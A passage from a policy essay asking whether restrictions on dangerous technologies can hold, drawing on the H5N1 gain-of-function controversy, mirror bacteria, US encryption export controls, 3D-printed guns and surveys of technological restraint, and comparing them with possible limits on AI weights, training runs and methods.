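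Fouchier also argued that the changes in his virus already existed separately in wild viruses, so they might combine naturally. This is a good reason to monitor wild viruses, but it has little bearing on whether to give instructions to someone who wants to start an epidemic. D. A. Henderson, who had led the campaign to eradicate smallpox, feared that the research could be used this way. In *The ultimate biological threat*, Henderson (2012) argued against publication because a virus as deadly as H5N1 and as contagious as pandemic flu would be a weapon "unknown even in science fiction".

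In February 2012 flu experts met at the World Health Organization (WHO) in Geneva and favoured publishing both papers in full after a security review. In *Go-ahead for bird flu study publication after security check (Update)* (2012), Fouchier, who had a stake in the outcome, described this as the consensus. At the end of March, the advisory board reversed its position, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after further changes.

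NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the majority's reasons: the revised papers did not seem to give anyone the means to make a virus that was both highly lethal and airborne, the data might help people track wild viruses, and censorship could damage cooperation with countries where H5N1 was common. The majority still wanted Fouchier to leave out any information that would enable someone to make such a virus. The six dissenters thought his paper already contained such information.

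So the board never accepted that withholding information was pointless. It agreed that both teams had used well-known techniques, and concluded from this that other laboratories would probably consider similar experiments and that governments needed guidelines for them. People who make the genie objection start from the same fact but conclude that rules are useless.

*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May. Fouchier had to wait for the Dutch government, whose export rules on dual-use research (work that can serve good or harmful ends) had kept him from describing his mutations at a Royal Society meeting, according to Science News' *Designer Flu*. He got a licence, and *Science* published his paper in June. The Dutch government could use its export law to hold back a scientific paper, much as Washington later held back Claude Fable 5, but it chose not to do so for long.

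Because both papers were published, nobody can say whether redaction would have worked. Nobody is known to have used them for an attack in the fourteen years since, but that doesn't prove publication was harmless. If the chance of an attack had been 2% a year, there would still have been a 75% chance of fourteen years without one. At 20% a year, that chance would have been only 4%. The absence of known attacks is therefore evidence against a high yearly risk but only weak evidence against a low one, and even a low yearly risk of a pandemic could be far too high.

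### The scientists' pause and the government's

In January 2012, while the papers were still under review, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to a 60-day pause on research that would make H5N1 viruses more transmissible in mammals. No law required the pause, which they extended to a year. They could coordinate fairly easily because they were few, knew one another's work, and would lose little if everyone stopped together.

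In February 2013 the US health department issued the rules they were waiting for, a framework for funding such research. A proposal had to meet seven criteria. One was that the altered virus could also arise by natural evolution, so that scientists would not create a danger the world would otherwise never face. Others were that the question mattered greatly to public health and that no safer method could answer it. Officials above the funding agency then had to approve the project.

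In 2014, U.S. government scientists shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated samples of a mild bird flu with H5N1. None of these accidents involved gain-of-function research, as Epstein points out, but they weakened the case for trusting laboratories with altered viruses. On 17 October the U.S. government (2014) stopped new federal funding for projects likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals through the air. (MERS is a deadly respiratory disease related to SARS.) Agency heads could exempt work that was urgently necessary for public health or national security.

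Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research* reported that officials could only ask other researchers to stop voluntarily. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist who had worried about such experiments, welcomed the suspension. Kawaoka, who already had government approval for further H5N1 studies, told NPR (2014) that he did not know what else critics needed and that repeated pauses would slow work on vaccines.

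The pause affected few projects. The Congressional Research Service counted letters to at least 14 institutions about 18 grants or contracts, while the NIH institute for infectious diseases alone had awarded 1,008 grants in the 2013 fiscal year. The final count was 21 projects, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. NIH let ten of them continue and kept eight flu studies and three MERS studies on hold, according to Science Trends' *U.S. Has Lifted A 3-Year Long Ban On Creating Deadly Viruses*.

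If that breakdown is right, officials decided on review that nearly half of the projects they had first stopped did not need stopping. In Anderljung and Hazell's terms, the pause was poorly targeted at the start. Researchers complained at once. GBH's *Scientists Fight For Superbug Research As U.S. Pauses Funding* (2014) reports that one researcher told the advisory board that her order from NIH covered the surveillance of circulating flu viruses, and another told it that the pause had come at the worst possible time for MERS, which was infecting people that month. The exemptions corrected some of the mistakes.

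Officials also had to judge which experiments fell under the pause. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* describes how NIH reviewers in 2016 cleared American-funded coronavirus work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. U.S. Right to Know campaigns on the subject, so its reading of the emails deserves caution. Whether covid-19 had anything to do with laboratory work remains disputed, and this episode does not settle the question.

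### From review to prohibition

NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017 because the health department had issued a new framework for reviewing risky proposals, as NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* explains. Officials had not yet decided what to do about the flu and MERS studies on hold, according to UW–Madison's *NIH lifts 3-year ban on funding risky virus studies*.

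In May 2024 the Biden administration published a broader policy for all federal agencies. Epstein criticises it for dropping the principle that scientists should not build pandemic pathogens that nature would be very unlikely to produce. He also notes that, like every earlier policy, it applied only to government-funded research.

The Biden policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, the order ended federal funding of "dangerous" gain-of-function research and told his science office to revise or replace the Biden policy within 120 days. NIH sent notices in May and June about ending or suspending such projects. The replacement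 was more than ten months late.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, bars federal funding for research that aims at, achieves, or runs a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a biological agent more harmful or more contagious and bringing back an extinct one. Research that could only potentially produce such an outcome may still get funding after an independent body has reviewed it. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

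Jay Bhattacharya, the director of NIH, called the new U.S. policy the first explicit prohibition in the agency's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Wain-Hobson, a longtime critic of experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's, reads the policy as barring them and approves of it in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*. Others worry that it will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026).

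SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some people who want tighter rules fear the wording is too vague. Earlier policies relied mainly on lists of pathogens, but Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* explains that the new one may apply to any biological agent. That breadth makes the wording vague. Researchers can't evade the policy by choosing an unlisted virus, but they also can't look up whether a project is allowed.

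The ban has two gaps. Institutions that take federal money must monitor their privately funded work and report any dangerous projects, but a company that takes none is only encouraged to follow similar rules. According to a footnote, stopping all such research in the United States would take a new statute. The ban also leaves out purely computational work, including software that designs new biological agents, unless it involves foreign countries or people on a government list, though it does apply once someone proposes to make the agent in a laboratory. The White House plans a group to monitor research that combines AI and biology.

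Agencies had until 17 November to issue guidance under one section of the policy and until mid-January 2027 under another. The suspension that Trump ordered in 2025 remains in force until they do.

### Which part of the claim failed

| Restriction | Dates | Whom it bound | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to redact two papers | December 2011 to March 2012 | Nobody, legally | Journals published both |
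| Voluntary pause | January 2012 to January 2013 | 39 researchers | They ended it as new funding rules neared |
| Funding pause | October 2014 to December 2017 | Projects with federal money | Ten of 21 projects continued early; a review process replaced the pause |
| Suspension by executive order | Since May 2025 | Projects with federal money | Continues until agencies apply the 2026 policy |
| Ban on funding | Policy of July 2026 | Projects with federal money, plus some duties to report private work | Too recent to judge |

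The inevitability claim has arguably proved wrong so far for human cloning, but not clearly for gain-of-function research. Two teams had already succeeded when the first restriction began, their papers are public, and the American government resumed considering such projects after three years. The funding pause also did not bind foreign laboratories funded by their own governments. It is hard to know whether research moved to them, since they had no reason to report to the American government.

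The narrower claim that competing scientists and their funders cannot stop did prove false. They stopped twice, once without any legal pressure. The scientists paused work for a year on a subject they considered urgent, and officials held up at least eleven projects for three years.

How much the pause improved safety depends on the risk of each project, which specialists dispute. If each had a 0.1% chance per year of causing a catastrophic accident, eleven projects over three years would have had about a 3% chance of causing one. The pause would have removed that risk while it lasted, even though it did not stop anyone abroad. But if the same researchers did the same experiments later, the pause mostly postponed the risk, unless the new reviews made the work safer.

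The people who called redaction futile may also have been right, since nobody tested it. The board said that the country lacked a way to give sensitive details only to the researchers who needed them. Building one might have shown whether such details can stay private among hundreds of scientists. It would have raised a problem similar to the one Anthropic faced in choosing which defenders could use Mythos Preview.

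### Mirror bacteria

The advisory board said in 2012 that officials should deal with dangerous research early, not when a manuscript is ready. Some biologists are now trying to do this with mirror bacteria, which do not currently exist. Many of the molecules of life come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and living things use almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms.

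In December 2024, 38 researchers warned in *Science* against making a mirror bacterium unless strong evidence of safety emerged, and set out their argument in a 299-page technical report. They fear that it could infect people, animals and plants and spread without natural enemies, because immune systems and predators would fail to recognise it and most medicines would not work against it. Several of them had seen mirror organisms as a long-term goal but changed their minds after studying the risks, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. They estimated that the ability to make a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away.

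The danger is uncertain because nobody can test it. A mirror bacterium would find fewer nutrients it could use. British government advisers have suggested that its reversed structure might hinder some ways of infecting ordinary cells, according to KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни* ("The danger of mirror life").

In July 2026 researchers at RAND's *Mirror Life* (2026) project published a strategy to prevent anyone in the world from creating mirror life. They expect that once one such organism exists, the knowledge of how to reproduce it could spread too fast to contain, so they want governments to act before then, as Barnett does with dangerous AI models. But their plan cannot rely on a chokepoint. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, they consider secrecy infeasible because the materials and skills are available around the world,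 and they want the United States to work with China first, since a bloc of allies might provoke the competition it was meant to prevent. They concede that some scientists may go ahead anyway because they doubt the danger, think they can control it, or want a weapon.

Governments have done little so far. On 31 July 2026, Parker, Crawford and colleagues wrote in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* that no government had yet set out a policy response. The American funding ban, published three days earlier, covers mirror organisms, but only in a footnote and only for federal money. The UN secretary-general's scientific advisers issued a warning in 2026, and specialists met at a conference in Singapore on 28 September.

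Restraint should be easier with mirror bacteria than it was with bird flu. A ban on the bird flu work would have ended projects that Fouchier and Kawaoka were already running and believed would protect the public. Few people would lose much by agreeing now not to make mirror bacteria, because chemists can still make individual mirror molecules without making a living mirror cell. Some of those molecules may become useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Those who have agreed have also given up nothing so far, since no laboratory can make a mirror bacterium yet, and the first real test of their agreement will come when one can.

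## Encryption, printed guns, and what decides whether a restriction holds

The genie objection is strongest when the thing to be restricted is software, because anyone with a computer can copy a file, whereas making the first mirror bacterium will require a laboratory. The best historical evidence for the objection comes from strong encryption, which the United States tried for decades to keep from spreading abroad, and from the design files for 3D-printed guns.

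### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, in effect a very long number, can read it. After the Second World War, armies and governments were almost the only buyers, and American law classed encryption with munitions. An exporter needed a licence that named the actual customer, and the State Department could refuse the licence even if that customer could easily buy something similar elsewhere.

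Encryption became a civilian subject in the 1970s. The US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977 for its own sensitive but unclassified information, and academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first exchanging a secret key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, hoped for legal limits on research and publication but got only a recommendation that authors voluntarily show it their papers. Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, call the NSA's effort a dramatic failure.

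They also argue that the government did much better with export controls, which were "remarkably effective" in reducing the use of encryption abroad and at home. Americans could legally use strong encryption, but a typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and security works badly unless engineers build it in from the start. A company that made a strong version for Americans and a weak one for everyone else would have paid for two products and shown foreign customers they were getting the worse one. Most companies therefore sold everyone weak encryption or none.

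Whitfield Diffie co-invented public-key cryptography, and he and Susan Landau both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company, when they wrote this. They had reason to stress the damage the controls did to Americans, but that damage is also evidence against the claim that the controls changed nothing.

The government had not expected to stop encryption permanently. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), one aim of the controls was to delay its spread, and senior intelligence officials accepted that their ability to read other people's messages would decline in the long run. The other aim was to learn about new products and influence them, since companies had to show the government what they wanted to export.

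In 1992 the government agreed to streamline exports of software whose keys were no longer than 40 bits. Each additional bit doubles the number of possible keys. In 1993 Michael Wiener, a Canadian engineer, presented a design for a $1 million machine that could try every 56-bit DES key in seven hours. The search times below assume the machine could test keys of any length at the same speed.

| Key length | Status under American rules | Time to try every key |
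|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | Easier to export from 1992 | 0.4 seconds |
| 56 bits (DES) | Decontrolled in January 2000 | 7 hours |
| 64 bits | Decontrolled for mass-market products in January 2000 | 75 days |
| 80 bits | Used in a 1993 government standard with a built-in trapdoor | About 13,000 years |

Few people adopted the standard with the trapdoor, which would have let the government read their messages. The 40-bit limit was more useful to the NSA than the table suggests, because most spying does not target a single message. Diffie and Landau explain that interception equipment has a fraction of a second to select a message for recording. If even a few percent of the world's messages had used 40-bit keys, that selection would have been difficult. The NSA was therefore concerned about how many people used encryption, not only whether a few did.

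### Pretty Good Privacy

Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote an email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. It appeared in the United States as free software in June 1991 and soon spread abroad. In October 1993, Zimmermann told a House subcommittee that PGP was the worldwide de facto standard for encrypting email (Zimmermann 1993, *Testimony of Philip Zimmermann*). Amnesty International was using it, and a correspondent in Latvia had written that it was in use from the Baltic to the Far East.

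Zimmermann made the genie argument in almost every form. He said that trying to stop encryption was "like trying to legislate the tides and the weather". He had written PGP from published research, so somebody else could have written it anywhere, and people were already writing similar software. He also said that export controls hurt American software companies, which could not sell good encryption abroad even though Americans could import it. He admitted that encryption could help criminals hide, but thought the benefit to everyone else was worth it.

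The Customs Service was by then investigating how PGP had left the country, and Zimmermann was a target. He faced a maximum sentence of 51 months, according to Arthur in *The Independent*. He said he had not put the program on the internet himself. IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996) reports that an assistant US attorney in San Jose announced on 11 January 1996 that he was dropping the case.

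Prosecutors gave no explanation, but Diffie and Landau suspect that MIT Press's publication of PGP's complete source code as a book played a part. The typeface made it easy to scan the code back into a working program, and the government did not challenge the publisher's implied free-speech claim. The rules issued at the end of 1996 exempted printed source code but still controlled the same code on a disk.

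Businesses were making the argument too. The subtitle of Masson's *The Genie Let Loose* (1996) calls the export restrictions "ineffectual" and their effect on business "deleterious". These claims are compatible, though Hirschman might have suspected a contradiction, because the rules could fail to keep encryption from foreigners and still cost American companies sales.

### Why the government gave way

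In November 1996 President Clinton moved most civilian encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department. In a memorandum in the *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (Clinton, 1996), he cited the growing use of encryption to protect private data, the importance of the encryption market to the American economy, and his view that the Commerce Department's controls would be sufficient.

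President Clinton rejected the argument that foreign competition made export controls pointless. His executive order, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (Clinton, 1996), states that exports could harm national security even where comparable products were available abroad. It excused officials from rules requiring them to consider foreign products, on the ground that the relevant facts were secret, so nobody outside the government could check his claim. Diffie and Landau add that the officials who handled licences moved to Commerce with the work, so companies expected little to change.

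The larger change came in September 1999, when the White House announced that companies could export encryption of any key length, after one technical review, to private customers anywhere except seven countries that it accused of sponsoring terrorism. The rule took effect in January 2000 (Bureau of Export Administration, *Revisions to Encryption Items*, 2000). *Preserving America's Privacy and Security in the Next Century* (Cohen, Reno and colleagues, 1999), the report behind the change, says that the old balance had become increasingly difficult to keep because of the needs of electronic commerce, better foreign products, the growing number of sellers and new ways of distributing software.

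Two of those reasons are close to the genie objection, but the need for encryption in commerce supports a different argument, that the controls were blocking something valuable. The Defense Department had reached the same conclusion about its own needs. About 95% of its communications travelled over public circuits or used commercial products, so weak commercial encryption left the military exposed too.

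At the White House's *Press Briefing by Deputy National Security Advisor Jim Steinberg* (1999), Attorney General Janet Reno said the change would mean that "more terrorists and criminals will use encryption". John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, denied that it was a relaxation. He said the old rules, which varied by country, industry and key length, were so complicated that people made mistakes. The government kept the technical review, reports on where products had gone, and the power to refuse sales to foreign governments. Hamre told a reporter that government sales still needed licences "because we insisted on it".

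Officials also had reasons they said little about. The trade site CIOL pointed to a May 1999 federal court ruling that the restrictions were unconstitutional, bills in Congress that would have ended them, and industry lobbying before the 2000 election. The government may therefore have given way to judges and voters as much as to technology. It kept to its decision under severe pressure, as the title of a later article by Diffie and Landau, *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy*, indicates.

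### Whether the controls failed

*Regulating Contested Reality*, published in Technology's Stories, calls American encryption regulation a failure, and it did fail to stop people determined to have strong encryption. From 1991, anyone who could install PGP could have it, including criminals. The controls mostly weakened the products used by people who never thought about encryption. In Anderljung and Hazell's terms, the restriction was badly targeted, at least as a measure against criminals.

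The export controls did better at preserving mass interception, though it is hard to say how much better. Diffie and Landau wrote in 2000 that encryption protected only a minuscule fraction of the world's communications. They attributed this partly to the difficulty of building encryption into systems and to its having little value until nearly everyone uses it. Those obstacles outlasted the controls. The share of web pages loaded in Firefox that used encryption did not reach half until around the beginning of 2017. If export rules had been the main barrier, the change should have come sooner.

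The controls also did unintended harm. In 2015 researchers disclosed two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, that worked because many websites and browsers still accepted the weak keys designed for export in the 1990s. An attacker could trick both ends of a connection into using these keys. The rule was still making ordinary users less safe fifteen years after it ended, and it had never restricted the people Reno was worried about.

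### Printed guns

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group led by law student Cody Wilson, published files for the Liberator, a single-shot pistol that a 3D printer could make almost entirely from plastic. People downloaded the files more than 100,000 times in about two days. The State Department then ordered Wilson to remove them while it decided whether he had broken the same arms-export regulations that had covered PGP. He complied, but copies were already on the file-sharing site The Pirate Bay.

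The order completely failed to recall the files. That may not have mattered much in 2013, because the Liberator was a poor weapon. Police in New South Wales printed two that month, and one burst when they fired it.

Wilson's group sued in 2015, and in 2018 the Trump administration settled by agreeing to let it publish. At the end of July a federal judge in Seattle blocked the settlement at the request of several states. In 2020 the administration moved most civilian firearms from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's, as Clinton had done with encryption. The Commerce Department still required a licence to post online the files that can directly print a gun's frame or receiver, the part that American law treats as the gun itself. By then New Jersey had made it a crime to give such files to unlicensed people in the state.

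None of this stopped better designs from appearing. The FGC-9, a semi-automatic weapon whose design anonymous enthusiasts released in 2020, needs no commercially made gun parts, so people in countries with strict gun laws can build it. Rebels in Myanmar have used it against the military government. In December 2024 American police said the man accused of killing the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare was carrying a partly printed pistol and silencer when they arrested him.

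Printed guns have nevertheless changed violence much less than the downloads suggested they would. In most of the United States, buying a gun is easier than printing one. Elsewhere, the maker still needs ammunition, which a printer cannot produce and which countries such as Britain and Japan control tightly. Building a printed gun also takes some skill. The man who attacked a synagogue in Halle, Germany, in 2019 brought home-made weapons, some with printed parts, and they jammed repeatedly. He killed two people and had plainly hoped to kill many more.

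Laws against making or owning printed guns have had some effect too. In 2014 a Japanese court sentenced Yoshitomo Imura to two years in prison after he showed his printed guns in online videos, but a person who prints one in secret is much harder to find.

The restrictions on files have probably made the designs a little harder to get, by keeping them off large, respectable websites and deterring companies from selling them. They have probably done little more, since anyone who wants the files can get them. The rules on physical things are more promising. American police reported recovering about 20,000 suspected home-made guns in 2021, roughly ten times as many as in 2016, but a large share were made from kits of nearly finished parts, not with printers. In 2022 the government began to treat many of those kits as firearms, which need serial numbers and background checks, and the Supreme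 Court upheld the rule in 2025. A government can inspect a company that ships kits, but it has no comparable way to inspect everyone who owns a printer.

### Six features

Encryption and files for printing guns differ from each other, and from other technologies that people have called unstoppable, in several ways that seem to affect whether a restriction holds. In the table, "one breach" means a single violation, and the last three rows divide AI into parts that behave differently.

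| Case | Copies freely? | Scarce input | Who can do it | Demand | Violations visible? | Is one breach enough for disaster? | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong encryption | Yes | None | Anyone, once a programmer has written it | High among businesses, slow to grow among the public | Rarely | No | Use delayed; most controls lifted in 2000 |
| Printed guns | Files do, guns do not | Ammunition, in some countries | Many thousands of people | Low where other guns are easy to get | Publication yes, printing no | No | Files everywhere, limited use |
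| Human cloning | The method does | Eggs, surrogate mothers, embryologists | A few skilled teams | Low | Probably, in time | No | No verified case |
| Risky virus research | Papers do | Trained staff, secure laboratories | Specialist laboratories | Moderate, mostly from public funders | If published | Possibly | Two pauses, then work resumed |
| Nuclear weapons | Designs partly do | Uranium or plutonium | Most states, in time | High in a few states | Tests and large plants | For a city | Nine nuclear powers |
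| Released AI weights | Yes | Hardware, for the largest models | Anyone with the hardware | Very high | Hosting yes, private use no | Depends on the model | No recall of a popular model |
| Largest AI training runs | No | Advanced chips | A few companies | Very high | The site yes, its purpose less so | Possibly, if someone releases the result | Brief pauses |
| AI training methods | Yes, once known | Chips and skill to use them | Many research groups | Very high | Rarely | Not without chips | Secrecy slows their spread |

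Free copying alone does not determine whether a restriction holds. The method for cloning mammals has been public since 1997, and anyone can read the bird flu papers, but using either still takes slow physical work and other people's help. Gun files fall between cloning and encryption. The file provides most of the design, and the rest of the work takes a cheap machine and some patience. An encryption program requires no further work because it is the whole product.

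Demand matters about as much. Few people wanted clones, and a scarce input made the work difficult for those who did. Uranium enrichment was also difficult, but several governments wanted a bomb badly enough to persist. No rule in the table kept a freely copied thing from people who strongly wanted it. The encryption controls came closest, because most users did not care and the companies that served them obeyed.

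A government can tolerate fewer violations of a rule when a single one could cause a disaster, though this does not affect how often people break the rule. It can put up with a few hundred criminals using PGP, but perhaps not with one release of a pandemic virus.

Five historical cases are too few to separate the effects of six features, especially when those features tend to occur together. Anything that can be copied freely is also hard to see and open to many people. Visibility could explain the same cases nearly as well as scarcity.

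### Where AI fits

Released weights look most like PGP. A government could reuse the argument in Clinton's 1996 order that officials must control encryption software because of what it can do, whatever its value as information. Weights are also useful mainly because they can be run. American courts did not settle whether that reasoning survives the free-speech objection, because the government loosened the rules while the cases were pending.

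The resemblance is weaker when it comes to who can make the next file. Zimmermann could say that PGP "could have popped up anywhere" because one programmer had written it from the open literature. Individuals can also design printed guns, which is why suppressing the Liberator did nothing to prevent the FGC-9. A leading AI model comes from a company with thousands of chips, and a government can regulate that company before it publishes. As training gets cheaper, more models will come from individuals working from published research, as Zimmermann did.

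A ban on publishing the weights of strong models would probably work as the encryption controls did, mostly by restraining respectable companies, while determined users kept their copies. It might also leave honest users with worse tools for defence, as the 40-bit limit did.

The largest training runs are closer to nuclear weapons than to software, because they need scarce chips and large sites. But Korzekwa (2023) points out in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* that while a nuclear power station under construction is unmistakable, inspectors may struggle to tell a data centre training an AI from one updating a search engine. They would need to know what the chips are doing as well as where they are.

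Training AI models also differs from making nuclear weapons because companies do it to earn money. A company that stops training gives up income from customers who are already paying, while a government that disarms gives up weapons it hopes never to use. Each new model can earn money as soon as it is on sale, whereas a nuclear programme yields nothing for years.

Training methods fall between weights and chips in how well they can be restricted, because a method can be copied freely but is useless without chips. The NSA's failure to get legal control over academic cryptography research in the 1970s is a direct and discouraging precedent. But AI companies have commercial reasons to keep their methods secret, which the university cryptographers did not have. Barnett's proposed limits on AI research would test how much more a government can restrict than companies already keep secret for their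 own benefit.

The 40-bit limit on encryption keys became stricter every year, because faster computers made short keys easier to break. This left honest users more exposed, so the pressure to raise the limit kept growing. A limit on the number of operations used to train an AI model instead becomes looser as training becomes more efficient, so the companies it binds have less reason to complain and the government has more reason to keep lowering it.

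### How often restraint has worked

Researchers have begun to collect cases in which people held back from a technology. The governance researcher Matthijs Maas lists many in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). The United States abandoned plans for missiles powered by nuclear ramjets, treaties ended its Vietnam-era weather-control programmes, and Edward Teller's ten-gigaton bomb, some 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, was never built. Maas concludes that the record of restraint is imperfect but better than people at the time often expected.

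He found that technologies were held back for many reasons besides fear of the danger. Some projects ended because of cost or quarrels between departments, and English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. He does not expect AI to be easy to restrain. He thinks past restraint was more likely if a technology took many steps to develop with no profit along the way, if one institution controlled it, or if the public disliked it, and that these conditions are weak or missing for AI.

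The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* at AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looks for cases in which an actor could have gained a lot from a technology but gave it up because it would harm others. Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at the group, studied three such cases. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists about ten more as plausible but uninvestigated, including airships and human genetic engineering.

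| Case | What holding back may have cost | What held people back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering, or cooling the planet deliberately | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and campaigners opposed even small experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year | Local opposition, accidents, costly safety rules |
| Vaccine trials that infect volunteers on purpose | For covid-19, $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives | Review boards, which take the blame for harm but get no credit for benefits |

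Korzekwa, who drew the lessons from these studies, thinks social norms can hold back even very valuable technologies, especially when enforceable rules support those norms. He also found that banning a technology's use slows its development, because engineers learn by building. For example, limits on nuclear plants kept builders from learning to build them more cheaply. He thinks this may not apply to AI, because developers might make dangerous systems with little public deployment.

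Norms can also disappear quickly. Climate scientists avoided research on geoengineering until 2006, when Paul Crutzen, a prominent colleague, published a paper on it. Within two years the number of papers grew more than twentyfold.

Korzekwa's biggest doubt is whether anyone was tempted to cool the planet. Doing so might be worth trillions to the world, but no company could collect the money. If nobody could profit, holding back required little restraint. The temptation to build AI is much clearer, since Microsoft had put $10 billion into OpenAI by the time he wrote.

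### Which cases people remember

Any estimate of how often restraint works depends on which cases it includes. Maas argues that people remember weapons that a treaty failed to stop but mostly forget proposed weapons that nobody built. When people do notice an unbuilt technology, they tend to assume that it would never have worked.

Suppose people strongly wanted 100 dangerous technologies, built 70 of them and held back from the other 30. If historians remember nine in ten of the technologies people built but only one in five of those people didn't build, they will recall 63 failures of restraint and six successes. They will conclude that restraint works about 9% of the time, when the true figure is 30%.

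Lists like Maas's have the opposite bias, because their compilers go looking for restraint. Maas has said that his survey has about 160 candidates, many of which need much more analysis. Nobody has made a matching list of the technologies that went ahead. If 240 had gone ahead and all 160 candidates were genuine, restraint would have worked in 40% of cases. If 100 of the candidates were projects that hardly anyone wanted or that could not have worked, the figure would drop to 20%. Early electric cars are one doubtful candidate. Maas attributes their decline partly to a feeling that petrol cars were more masculine, but batteries of that time were also heavy and weak, which is a technical limit rather than restraint.

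Nuclear weapons are a rare case where we can count both the programmes that led to a lasting arsenal and those that did not. Maas estimates that states undertook or considered roughly 31 to 38 programmes. Nine states have weapons today, so about three quarters of the programmes did not produce a lasting arsenal, though some of those governments may never have seriously considered building one.

One way to tell whether people were restrained or just uninterested is to see what they do once a barrier is removed. Papers on geoengineering multiplied as soon as Crutzen broke the taboo, so the taboo had been holding researchers back, although nobody has since used geoengineering to cool the planet. American virologists who had paused their flu experiments wanted to resume them, so their pause was real restraint too. The evidence on encryption is mixed, since the public adopted it slowly once companies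 were free to sell it. The test can't yet be applied to human cloning, because no one has made it safe and then permitted it.

Once Anthropic stopped holding back models of the Mythos class, hundreds of millions of people had access to one within days, so a lack of customers could not explain a long halt in AI. A halt would have to overcome more demand than the restrictions on cloning or geoengineering ever faced, so the success of those restrictions is weak evidence that a halt would last.
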